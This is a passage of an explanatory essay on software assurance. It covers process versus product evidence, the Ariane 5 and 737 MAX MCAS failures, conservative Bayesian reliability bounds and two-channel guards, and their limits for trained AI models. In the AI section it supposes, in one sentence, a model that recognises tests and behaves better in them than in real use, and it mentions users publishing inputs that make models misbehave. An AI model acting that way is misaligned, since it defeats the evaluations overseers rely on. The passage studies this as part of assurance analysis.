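In 2007 a National Research Council committee accepted that better processes can lead to better software. It concluded, however, that the correlation is too weak for a good process to be evidence that a particular program is dependable.

The committee contrasted software with factory production. A factory that makes a million identical bolts can test a sample to measure the quality of its process, and use that to predict the quality of the untested bolts. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so the quality of last year's autopilot is weak evidence of the quality of this year's. Even an organisation with the best process can still produce a seriously flawed program.

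The committee's alternative was to demand direct evidence about the product. The developer first states exactly which properties the system will have, in what environment and with what level of confidence. In Jackson's example of a radiotherapy machine, the critical property is that no patient receives an excessive dose. A limit on beam strength would be easier to state in terms of the software, but it is less directly related to the harm. The developer then uses tests and analysis to build a "dependability case", an assurance case for those properties. An outsider should be able to review the case for at most a tenth of what it cost to build. The developer may use any method, as long as the evidence is good enough.

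Process still has a supporting role, because someone must show that the program in service is the one the engineers tested. The committee also admitted that the new standard of evidence would be hard to meet. It thought that nobody could yet build software to an appropriate standard for many of the systems that society will want.

A safety case written for one system can have flaws that a shared standard guards against. A British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006, and Rushby reports that an independent review found its safety case worthless. Standards draw on the experience of a whole industry, while a single company's safety case may have few competent critics.

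### "The whole regime works"

Defenders of process assurance can grant nearly all of this. They may not know how much each objective contributes, but the aviation regime as a whole has an excellent record. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, says the large volume of safety-critical software in use demonstrates that process-based approaches work. A study for the FAA, which wanted to cut the cost of compliance, also credits the aviation standards with helping to produce software with excellent operational histories. Rushby has doubts, but thinks DO-178B seems effective, probably because it is based on experience and companies apply it diligently.

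This reply gives an airline passenger good reason to feel safe, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide what to do next. Ashmore himself shows one problem with having no number for software. In his example, a system fails if component C fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. C has a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ and the backup one of 10⁻². Analysts commonly assign the program an implausibly tiny figure, such as 10⁻³¹, so C appears to be the weak point and gets the attention. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the program, the chance that both it and the backup fail is 10⁻⁴ (assuming they fail independently). That is ten times the risk from C, so the engineers would have spent their money on the smaller risk.

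The reply also gives little guidance on what can safely be changed. People who want to save money argue that some of the objectives are unnecessary, and they may be right. Daniels fears that, without knowing why the standard works, the industry could drop something that matters and find out through an accident. Changes outside the standard carry the same risk, and the paperwork might still show every objective as satisfied. Rushby describes companies outsourcing avionics software to places without a tradition of safety culture, while aircraft manufacturers supervise their subcontractors less closely than before.

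A company in another industry can adopt all of DO-178C's objectives, but aviation's safety record is weak evidence that the company's products will be safe unless it also has aviation's trained operators, slow-changing designs and habit of investigating every accident.

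## Why did Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX fail despite process assurance?

Slow-changing designs help aviation partly because engineers can reuse what has already worked. But reuse can also carry an old assumption into a setting where it is false. This happened with the first Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996, and with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. The experienced organisations that built them had planned, tested, reviewed and documented their work at length.

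### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 found its direction and speed with an inertial reference unit, a package of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer. It carried two units with identical hardware and software, one active and one running alongside as a backup. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an older rocket on which the software had worked well.

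Before launch, a program in each unit worked out which way was down and which way was north. This alignment is meaningless once the rocket moves, but on Ariane 4 the program kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This was so that if controllers had to halt a countdown in its last few seconds, they could resume it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it to keep the two rockets' software alike.

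The program calculated a value that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

The specification required a unit to report any such error, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which used them as flight data. The main computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, began to break up, and then destroyed itself as it was designed to. If the value had stayed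 within its limit for ten more seconds, the alignment program would have stopped by itself.

Shutting down a computer makes sense after a random hardware fault, but not after a systematic fault, because the backup has the same fault. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. On flight 501, that culture led two computers to shut down when nothing was physically wrong with them.

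### What the Ariane engineers checked

The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might cause one and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected partly to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that each of the three had either a physical limit or a large safety margin. Horizontal speed was one of the three, and the reasoning held for it on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The board found no sign that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements.

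The tests had the same omission. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have run such a test by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that this would have exposed the fault.

The project had a second opportunity in its simulations of the complete flight. The original plan included real inertial units, but in 1992 the project decided to use software models instead, because the units had already passed their own tests, the simulator's signals were less precise than the real ones, and only a model could imitate the units' failures. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still thought the decision risky, because a system simulation is supposed to show whether all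 the parts work together in their new application.

In a complete process, a realistic system test would almost certainly have caught the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory of flight 501 and reproduced the failure. Comparing the program with its specification would not have helped, because the supplier had followed the specification, including the instruction to shut down. Meeting the coverage criteria that DO-178C sets for level A would not have helped either. The faulty conversion is a single instruction with no decision in it, so one simulated Ariane 4 flight would have covered it fully.

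Reviewers missed the problem too, although the board praised the project's documents as complete and traceable. Partners at several levels of the project had agreed to leave three variables unprotected. But the source code included no explanation of the decision, and an outside reviewer had little chance of noticing it among so many documents. The board recommended that reviewers consider the substance of an argument rather than check that someone had done the verification.

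The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency (CNES) had their own qualification review for launchers, which was not certification in the civil aviation sense. Six days after the explosion, they decided to strengthen the review's investigative powers, according to ESA's *Measures taken after 1st Ariane-5 test flight* (1996).

### How MCAS grew

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first approved in 1967, and the FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 by amending the existing certificate. After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to review that certification. The team, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

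Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first added it for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the handling requirements. A military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a version. After flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near the stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to those conditions. Air flows more weakly over the tail of a slow aircraft, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The review team's chairman, Christopher Hart, described MCAS as evolving from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

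Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the software requirements, which had only the high-speed values. Boeing did not revise the assessment when Revision D added the low-speed values, because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C.

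### One sensor

MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor and did not compare its reading with that of the sensor on the other side of the aircraft. It also had no adequate limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in response to a false reading.

The rules for amended certificates made this easy to overlook. Manufacturers had to assess whatever they changed and whatever the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require anyone to assess how the sensors could affect MCAS. The review team recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the assessment.

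Another Boeing analysis might have caught the problem, because it considered combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, however, Boeing analysed only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. Boeing already classed this combination as catastrophic, and MCAS could not make the classification worse, so Boeing did not repeat the analysis. A false reading from one sensor alone is far more likely, and MCAS had made it much more dangerous.

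The numbers in the safety assessment also depended on an unusual step. Boeing classed a false MCAS activation as hazardous, so the limit of 10⁻⁷ applied. To meet this limit, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 10⁻³, the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain unusual part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres at the time. The system itself then needed to achieve only

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴.

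The Joint Authorities Technical Review said this discount was not a standard approach. In its view, the guidance Boeing took the 10⁻³ from was meant for choosing flight tests. The discount also makes sense only if the failure is not hazardous in other conditions, but both aircraft crashed within minutes of an ordinary take-off.

### Four seconds

Boeing's main protection against a false MCAS command was the crew. It assumed that pilots would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

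4 × 0.27 = 1.08 degrees,

and Boeing thought that pilots could overcome this without trouble. If they took eight seconds, the movement would be twice as large.

The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know in advance which failure to expect and what to do about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure, but it found a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second part dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

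Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would bring the stabiliser back after each. It gave too little attention to the other cockpit warnings that the same false reading would set off, which could distract the crew from the moving stabiliser. Crews also could not look MCAS up, because its description was removed from the draft operating manual during certification. For the same reason, the FAA group responsible for assessing training needs was not fully aware of it.

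On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from the Indonesian investigation agency KNKT, begins its findings with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. The aircraft had behaved similarly on its previous flight, but the defect entry afterwards was incomplete, and nobody corrected the fault.

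Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add a procedure for a runaway stabiliser to the flight manual, but it did not order any change to MCAS. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and three days later the FAA grounded the aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people, 189 in the first and 157 in the second, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The order had been in force for four months by the second crash, which suggests that a written procedure was not enough protection.

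### Did Boeing follow the process?

Boeing only partly followed the assurance process for the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the existing rules on whether the MAX needed a new certificate and which regulations applied to it. Although Boeing had committed to meeting the objectives of ARP4754A, the edition of the aircraft-level guideline then in use, the team found numerous instances where it did not. Boeing instructed its engineers to remove a hazard through design, or at least to provide a warning, before relying on pilots, but for MCAS they relied on pilots first.

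The FAA's independent check on Boeing was also weak. The FAA delegated certification tasks to a Boeing organisation of roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The FAA initially kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. Hazard information reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and the description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. The review team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

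Following the process fully would probably have caught the problem with MCAS, though this is less certain than for Ariane 5. An assessment of Revision E would have made engineers consider MCAS at low speed. But if they had again assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, they might have reached the same reassuring conclusion. To avoid that, someone would have had to question a figure that came from the regulator's guidance.

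Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". The review team's findings support a more mixed conclusion. Some failures came from weak rules, which regulators need to change, and others came from not following good rules, which calls for better enforcement.

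### Meeting requirements and having the right ones

Like the A320's spoiler software at Warsaw, both systems largely met requirements that were wrong for their setting, and the repairs are good evidence for this. Boeing changed MCAS so that it operates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column. These changes correspond to the first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) review of the aircraft. All three specify new behaviour rather than correct code that had departed from its specification. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board similarly recommended adding trajectory data to the specifications and switching off the alignment program at lift-off.

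The description does not fit perfectly. The House committee's staff also argued that MCAS failed to meet its own design requirements. And some engineers would call the Ariane fault an ordinary programming error, since the programmer left out a check on one variable. The inquiry board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors", which covers both readings. But the same code was safe on Ariane 4, and it became dangerous on Ariane 5 because of the new trajectory, which the specification did not mention.

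### Are two famous failures a fair sample?

Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX are famous because they failed so badly, and successful launches don't get comparable inquiry reports. The Ariane board noted that reviewers on a programme of that size successfully handle thousands of problems and potential failures, and said that design errors of this type are hard to detect. In 1992 the missing test was one of a great many that someone might have wanted, though it looks obvious in hindsight.

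Two such cases cannot show how often process assurance fails, or that most faults lie in the requirements. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers make 1,000 coding mistakes and 10 mistakes in the requirements, and that verification removes 999 of the coding mistakes but none of the others. Ten of the 11 faults that reach service are then in the requirements, although these were only 1% of the original mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby call the MAX crashes a "typical (but egregious)" example of modern aircraft failures. Such failures may be typical partly because verification works well at removing coding mistakes.

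But the lesson about requirements does not depend on a rate, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a project can test and review a system extensively and still approve a dangerous requirement. The two inquiries show that in each case, engineers reused a design in new conditions without examining an assumption that had been reasonable before.

A sample of disasters also leaves out faults that people found in service and removed in time. On 30 October 2025, an Airbus A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down while cruising. The autopilot stayed engaged and the loss of altitude was brief, but the crew diverted to Tampa, with 15 reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). Airbus (2025) reported that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight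 controls. According to SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, the most likely trigger was a high-energy particle that flipped a bit in a computer's memory. EASA traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers.

On 28 November, 29 days after the flight, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA issued an emergency directive. The directive required airlines to replace one version of the computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) cited industry sources who put the number of affected aircraft at about 6,000, more than half of the A320 family in service. Regulators acted quickly after both this event and the 2018 Lion Air crash. But the FAA responded to the crash by changing the instructions to pilots and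 left the faulty design in service, whereas EASA required a change to the equipment.

The A320 recall still counts partly against process assurance, because the checks before release missed the weakness. It was also partly luck that the recall came before a crash, because the fault could have been more severe the first time. Clyde & Co report that, in the worst case, it could have moved the elevators enough to exceed the strength of the aircraft's structure.

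## How much does a limited failure-free record add to process evidence?

Before an airliner enters service, its software has completed the assurance process and flown perhaps a thousand test flights. By the rule of three, a thousand flights without a failure support only the claim that the software fails on at most about one flight in 300. The process evidence may also be wrong, as it was for the 737 MAX. Yet most airliners turn out to be very safe. Researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have worked out how strong a claim the process evidence and the failure-free flights support together.

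A regulator deciding whether an aircraft may fly needs to know the chance of an accident over a definite period, such as the next year or the life of the fleet, and does not strictly need the failure rate. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) argues that process evidence bears quite directly on this chance, because careful developers try to avoid faults altogether and may succeed with simple products. Software with no dangerous fault will never fail dangerously, so an assessor who is 90% sure that a program has no such fault can be at least 90% sure that it will get through its whole service life without a dangerous failure. To reach the same confidence from a failure rate, she would have to show a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁵ for a system that will face 10,000 demands.

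Engineers call this degree of belief, written θ here, the probability of perfection, or of fault-freeness. Software that is "perfect" in this sense may have any number of bugs, as long as none of them can cause the kind of failure at issue in the intended setting.

There is still a 10% chance that the program has a dangerous fault. If it does, it might fail on one flight in a hundred, and few regulators would accept that risk. A failure-free record helps reduce this remaining doubt.

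### Assuming the worst

Bayesian inference normally needs a complete prior distribution, which here means a degree of belief for every possible failure probability. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. Weather forecasters and bookmakers are good at assigning probabilities because they soon find out whether they were right, but a specialist in critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only beliefs she can defend and the analysis makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with them.

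Suppose that she can defend θ and nothing else. If the system is faulty, let it fail on each demand with probability q, independently of the other demands. The chance that a faulty system passes the first n demands is

x = (1 − q)ⁿ.

The chance that it passes those and a further rn demands is x¹⁺ʳ. A fault-free system passes them all. So the chance of passing the first n is θ + (1 − θ)x, and the chance of passing all of them is θ + (1 − θ)x¹⁺ʳ. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a system with n clean demands behind it survives rn more:

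(θ + (1 − θ)x¹⁺ʳ) / (θ + (1 − θ)x).

The assessor doesn't know x, so she uses the value between 0 and 1 that makes this fraction smallest. The fraction equals 1 at both extremes, because the tests would have caught any fault if x is 0, and a faulty system almost never fails if x is 1. The worst case is a system that fails rarely enough that it may pass the tests, but often enough that it may fail later. When r is 1, the minimum is 2√θ / (1 + √θ), at an x slightly under one half.

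She may also be unsure of q and spread her belief over many values, but this cannot take the answer below the minimum. The curve x¹⁺ʳ bends upwards, so its average over a spread of values is at least its value at the average x. Replacing the spread with its average leaves the bottom of the fraction unchanged and cannot raise the top.

The formula gives these lower bounds on the chance of no failure:

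| θ | Next n demands | Next 10n | Next 100n | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.905 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.828 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.50 |

A failure-free record adds a lot to confidence about a future period of the same length. It reduces an assessor's 5% doubt that the system will survive that period to 1.3%. Prior confidence also makes a large difference. After n failure-free demands, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no view about the failure rate, gives the system an even chance of surviving another n demands and one chance in 11 of surviving another 10n. For an assessor who starts with a probability θ of only 0.5 that the system is fault-free, these chances rise to 0.83 and 0.60.

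Over long horizons, though, the bound returns to θ. A thousand test flights add almost nothing to a prediction about a hundred million flights, so that prediction rests on the judgement about the process. The method works best when the system will face fewer demands in its life than testers can simulate. A shutdown system that expects 100 demands and has passed 1,000 tests has at least a 97% chance of a failure-free life, even if θ is only 0.5.

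### Where does θ come from?

If the long-range claim rests on θ, then θ needs to be justified. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggested that θ is what assurance levels provide. Meeting 71 objectives instead of 62 should make a certifier more confident that the software has no dangerous fault. They called this the first scientific explanation of how certification works in industries such as aviation. They proposed to test it, for example by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements, or by counting systems in service that had never failed in that way.

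The first idea relies on collecting opinions. The second is difficult because, as Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge, nobody can tell a fault-free product from one whose fault has not yet appeared. They reply that a long failure-free history at least makes it very likely that a product's failure probability is zero or close to it, and that their worst-case method can work with that. The assessor still has to decide whether the new product resembles the old ones.

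High confidence has sometimes been badly misplaced. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments made before operation were wrong. Even a modest doubt can greatly weaken an ambitious claim. In an example from Strigini (2025), a 10% chance that the true figure is 10⁻² raises a claimed 10⁻⁷ per mission to about 10⁻³.

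θ also has to cover the requirements, since a program can match its specification and still cause a disaster, as on Ariane 5.

### From one period to the next

Rushby and colleagues put the working life of an airliner type at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, so a thousand test flights cannot support a strong prediction over its whole life. Under an approach known as bootstrapping, the regulator initially needs only enough confidence for the first few months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports a longer or busier second period, and so on.

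Suppose θ is 0.95 and each period contains ten times as many flights as the record so far. A thousand flights support the next 10,000, the resulting 11,000 support 110,000 more, and after five periods the fleet has made about 161 million flights. At the start of each period, the chance of completing it without a failure is at least 0.96. The chance of a failure at any point across all the periods is still at most 5%, because that was the initial chance that the software had a fault.

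*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies the same reasoning to fleets of autonomous vehicles. With θ at 0.92, a clean record supports 95% confidence that five times as much further driving will also be free of mishaps. A growing fleet reaches that limit sooner than a fixed one. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so one clean year supports only √6 − 1 more years, or about 1.45. In one example, five vehicles operate on a restricted site for two years without a mishap, which would justify another ten years at that fleet size. If a factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet reaches the limit in only 10 months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to 15 months.

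Bootstrapping exposes the public to a system whose safety nobody has yet established. Bishop and colleagues accept this risk and offer their calculation as a way to limit it. Companies already start small and expand on intuition, and they can use the formula to tell when they are expanding too fast. The formula cannot make the first period safe, because that depends on θ and any earlier testing.

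A record of accidents alone also leaves out a lot of information. Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist cited by Bishop and colleagues, argues for updating the safety case throughout a vehicle's life, using indirect signs of danger as well as measured harm. Bishop and colleagues' method can include some of these signs if the assessor counts potential accidents, such as leaving a prescribed safe envelope, as mishaps. That makes the claim stronger and a clean record harder to achieve. Engineers will also find things to fix, and the existing record will then be for an earlier version of the system.

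### Sizewell B and the "possibly perfect" channel

Nuclear engineers have an easier version of this problem. Sizewell B, a power station in England, has two systems that can each shut down its reactor alone. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, which also check the system's hardware and manage its redundancy. According to Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, nobody in the early 1990s thought it plausible to claim that such a complex program was perfect. The primary system had to achieve a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and its target was 10⁻⁴.

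Statistical testing can demonstrate a target of 10⁻³. Testers simulate random demands in the proportions expected in real operation. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6, so the primary system must handle 4,600 demands without a failure. A target of 10⁻⁴ requires 46,000, which Littlewood and Rushby consider about the practical limit. Reactor protection suits this testing because demands are rare and short, and the software can return to the same starting state after each one.

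According to Bishop and colleagues, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a safety argument with two "legs". The first, "production excellence", covers how well the developers worked and corresponds roughly to θ. The second, "independent confidence-building measures", includes statistical testing and corresponds roughly to n. Statistical testing is more feasible for nuclear protection systems than in aviation because each system is one of several layers and rarely needs extreme reliability by itself.

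It is tempting to multiply Sizewell's two targets and claim 10⁻⁷ for the pair. But the demands that defeat one system may be difficult for the other as well, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programs. Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply legitimately. They do not use the second channel's failure probability. They use the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that it has any relevant fault at all. The first channel fails on a given demand with probability p_A. Whether the second channel is perfect doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so if both probabilities are known, a failure of the first channel is no evidence about it. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect second channel always fails when the first one does. The chance that both fail is then at most

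p_A × p_B.

The assessor has to estimate both numbers, and one misunderstanding of the plant could make both estimates wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for faults common to both channels, which makes the bound about C + p_A × p_B. Guidance for UK civil nuclear systems recommends claiming no better than 10⁻⁵ for common faults. With p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from C. Proving the second channel correct to a higher standard could remove at most the other half.

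### "Proven in use"

A supplier whose product has already run for years may hope to skip the special testing and rely on IEC 61508's annex on failure-free use, making what is often called a "proven in use" claim. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure. The annex's table for continuous use requires only 46 million hours at 99% confidence.

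Ladkin and Littlewood think that "plugging in the numbers" generally won't work. An operating system remembers earlier inputs, so a single trial is everything that happens between startup and shutdown, including the timing, and hardly any such sequence will occur twice. The calculation also requires the new use to have the same distribution of inputs as the old one. They insist on "identical" rather than "similar" distributions because some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. Ordinary logs may not contain that combination, but if the new application occasionally produces it, the software will stop doing its job, even though the two sets of inputs looked almost the same.

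The logs must also have recorded every failure, and the product must not depend on its surroundings in ways nobody has noticed. The developer of one moderately critical product assured assessors that the product did not use satellite positioning, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a jammer.

Requiring identical conditions is strict, and a supplier could reasonably ask for some credit when conditions change only a little. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) suggests how much in a worked example. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the system's reliability and has 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, where 9% of scenarios are adverse, compared with 14% in the old one. With no earlier record, her conservative confidence is 84.4%. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise it to about 89.9%, and further ones add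 little. The credit depends on her grounds for thinking the new setting is easier, whereas Ariane 5 was a harder setting for the software it inherited from Ariane 4.

### When one test resembles the next

So far, we have assumed that test outcomes are independent. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens if the assessor is not quite sure of this, by letting the outcome of one test affect the next. In the extreme case, a system either passes every test or fails every test. If a system's failure probability is one in 5,000, twice the Sizewell target of 10⁻⁴, its chance of passing 50,000 independent tests in a row is about one in 20,000. With perfectly dependent tests, its chance of passing them all is 99.98%, however many tests it takes.

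Their assessor is 5% confident that successive outcomes are positively correlated. At first, her conservative confidence in the 10⁻⁴ bound grows about as fast as it would with independent tests. Then it peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system never fails. If the tests were independent, a very long failure-free record would be surprising unless the failure probability were almost zero, and her prior gives little weight to values that low. The record would not be surprising if the tests were too easy or the checker missed failures, so it ends up supporting the suspicion that something is wrong with the testing.

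The collapse depends partly on that prior. Preliminary results suggest that the problem is much smaller for an assessor who gives some probability to the system being perfect, because a perfect system also passes every test. It probably doesn't disappear, though. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.5 to the system being perfect and 0.05 to it being faulty in a way that the tests could never reveal. However many tests it passes, her confidence that it is perfect cannot exceed 0.5 / 0.55, or about 91%.

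A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that each observed failure greatly increases the testing needed to support a claim. In some scenarios, a clean record even gives less confidence than one with a few failures, presumably because isolated failures show that the tests can detect faults. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Salako and Muhammad derived a general worst-case prediction that also covers records with failures. It assumes independent tests, and they warn that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

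### Which premises hold for general-purpose AI?

The bound needs a justified θ, a stable version of the system, a known operational profile, a reliable judge of failure, and a failure-free record. All of these are difficult to supply for general-purpose AI, especially θ. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong confidence in the absence of faults requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. They consider such confidence infeasible at present for trained models, because developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment and its inner workings are opaque. A general-purpose model also lacks the full set of requirements that would define a fault.

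Over a short period, an assessor can rely on a weaker belief than confidence that a system is perfect. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to be confident that a self-driving car for ordinary roads has no dangerous fault, so in one example they give the assessor 80% confidence that it causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. A car that good has at most a 1% chance of an accident over its first million kilometres, so treating it as perfect for that distance makes little difference. The same could be done for a chatbot if its developer could defend 80% confidence that it contributes to some serious harm in fewer than one in 100 million conversations. But a chatbot with a million conversations a day would reach the equivalent limit on its first day, and the developer would still have to justify the 80% figure.

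The requirement for a clean record rules out broad claims. Every major chatbot has given false or harmful answers, so for a claim such as "this model gives no harmful answers", θ is zero, which makes the bound zero too. Narrower claims, such as that a model has never given usable help with a nerve agent, may still have a clean record.

A failure-free record is only as reliable as the method used to detect failures. It is easy to tell whether a reactor has shut down, but a harmful answer may cause damage weeks later that the developer's logs don't capture. An automated grader that misses one kind of failure will also record each instance as a success. Further tests stop helping when failures go undetected in these ways, and they would also stop helping if a model could recognise tests and behaved better in them than in real use.

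The operational profile also changes. People find new uses for a model, and some look for inputs that make it misbehave. When one person publishes such an input, thousands of others can try it the same day. The resulting failures are strongly correlated, and last month's conversations may contain no sign of them.

Developers have more control over stability than over the other premises, since they can keep a version unchanged, but then they can't repair the problems they find. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) surveys research on evolving vehicle software, in which an assessor can carry evidence across an update if she has grounds to believe that the update was an improvement. Such grounds are hard to find for a retrained model, because training that fixes one behaviour may change others that nobody thought to check.

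Restricting a model to one task, as a hospital does if it uses the model only for discharge notes, helps with several premises. But errors in discharge notes are probably common enough to count directly, so the hospital hardly needs θ.

Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument is more promising, because it doesn't require confidence that the AI is free of faults. Suppose that an AI agent can make payments, and that a short conventional program blocks any payment above a fixed sum. Engineers can specify, verify and test that program, and defend a high probability that it is perfect. Even if they assume that the agent always misbehaves, the chance of an excessive payment is at most C + p_B. Bloomfield and Rushby favour such guards, but point out that the main difficulty is that many would themselves need AI to perceive what is going on. For example, nobody knows how to write a check for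 bad medical advice that is as simple as a payment limit.

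## What does process assurance show about a trained model?

If nobody can write a simple guard for a task, confidence in the system has to come from the AI itself, and so partly from how its developer made it. A conventional program consists of instructions that someone wrote for a reason. In a trained model, engineers write only a fairly short program. The rest is a very long list of numbers called weights, which a training procedure sets by running the model on examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly until the outputs are good enough.

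A neural network might examine images from an aircraft's nose camera and report whether there is a runway ahead, with a requirement that it detect runways in light rain. In a conventional program, a reviewer could use trace data to find and read the lines of code that implement this requirement. In the network, each output depends on a great many weights at once, and usually nobody can say which of them matter for rain.

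Coverage measurements, which show what code the tests missed, also stop being useful for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons (its units of calculation) to some degree. A single test, such as one photograph of a runway in sunshine, can therefore reach 100% coverage without showing how the network performs in rain.

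Bloomfield and Rushby describe another check, innocuity, in which engineers must show that any part of a system that the requirements did not call for has no unacceptable effect. For example, a program may need only a few trigonometric functions but come with a whole library of them. The engineers can list the unused functions and test or remove them. But if a hospital uses a large language model to summarise discharge notes, nearly everything the model can do is something the hospital never asked for. It may also write sonnets and discuss poisons, and nobody can list all of these abilities or remove them cleanly.

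Ordinary verification still works for the short program that runs the weights. Engineers can show that the network on the aircraft gives the same outputs as the one they tested in the laboratory, which is useful because the two usually run on different hardware. But if the laboratory version mistakes a wet motorway for a runway, an exact copy on the aircraft will too.

### Eight steps, and where they fail

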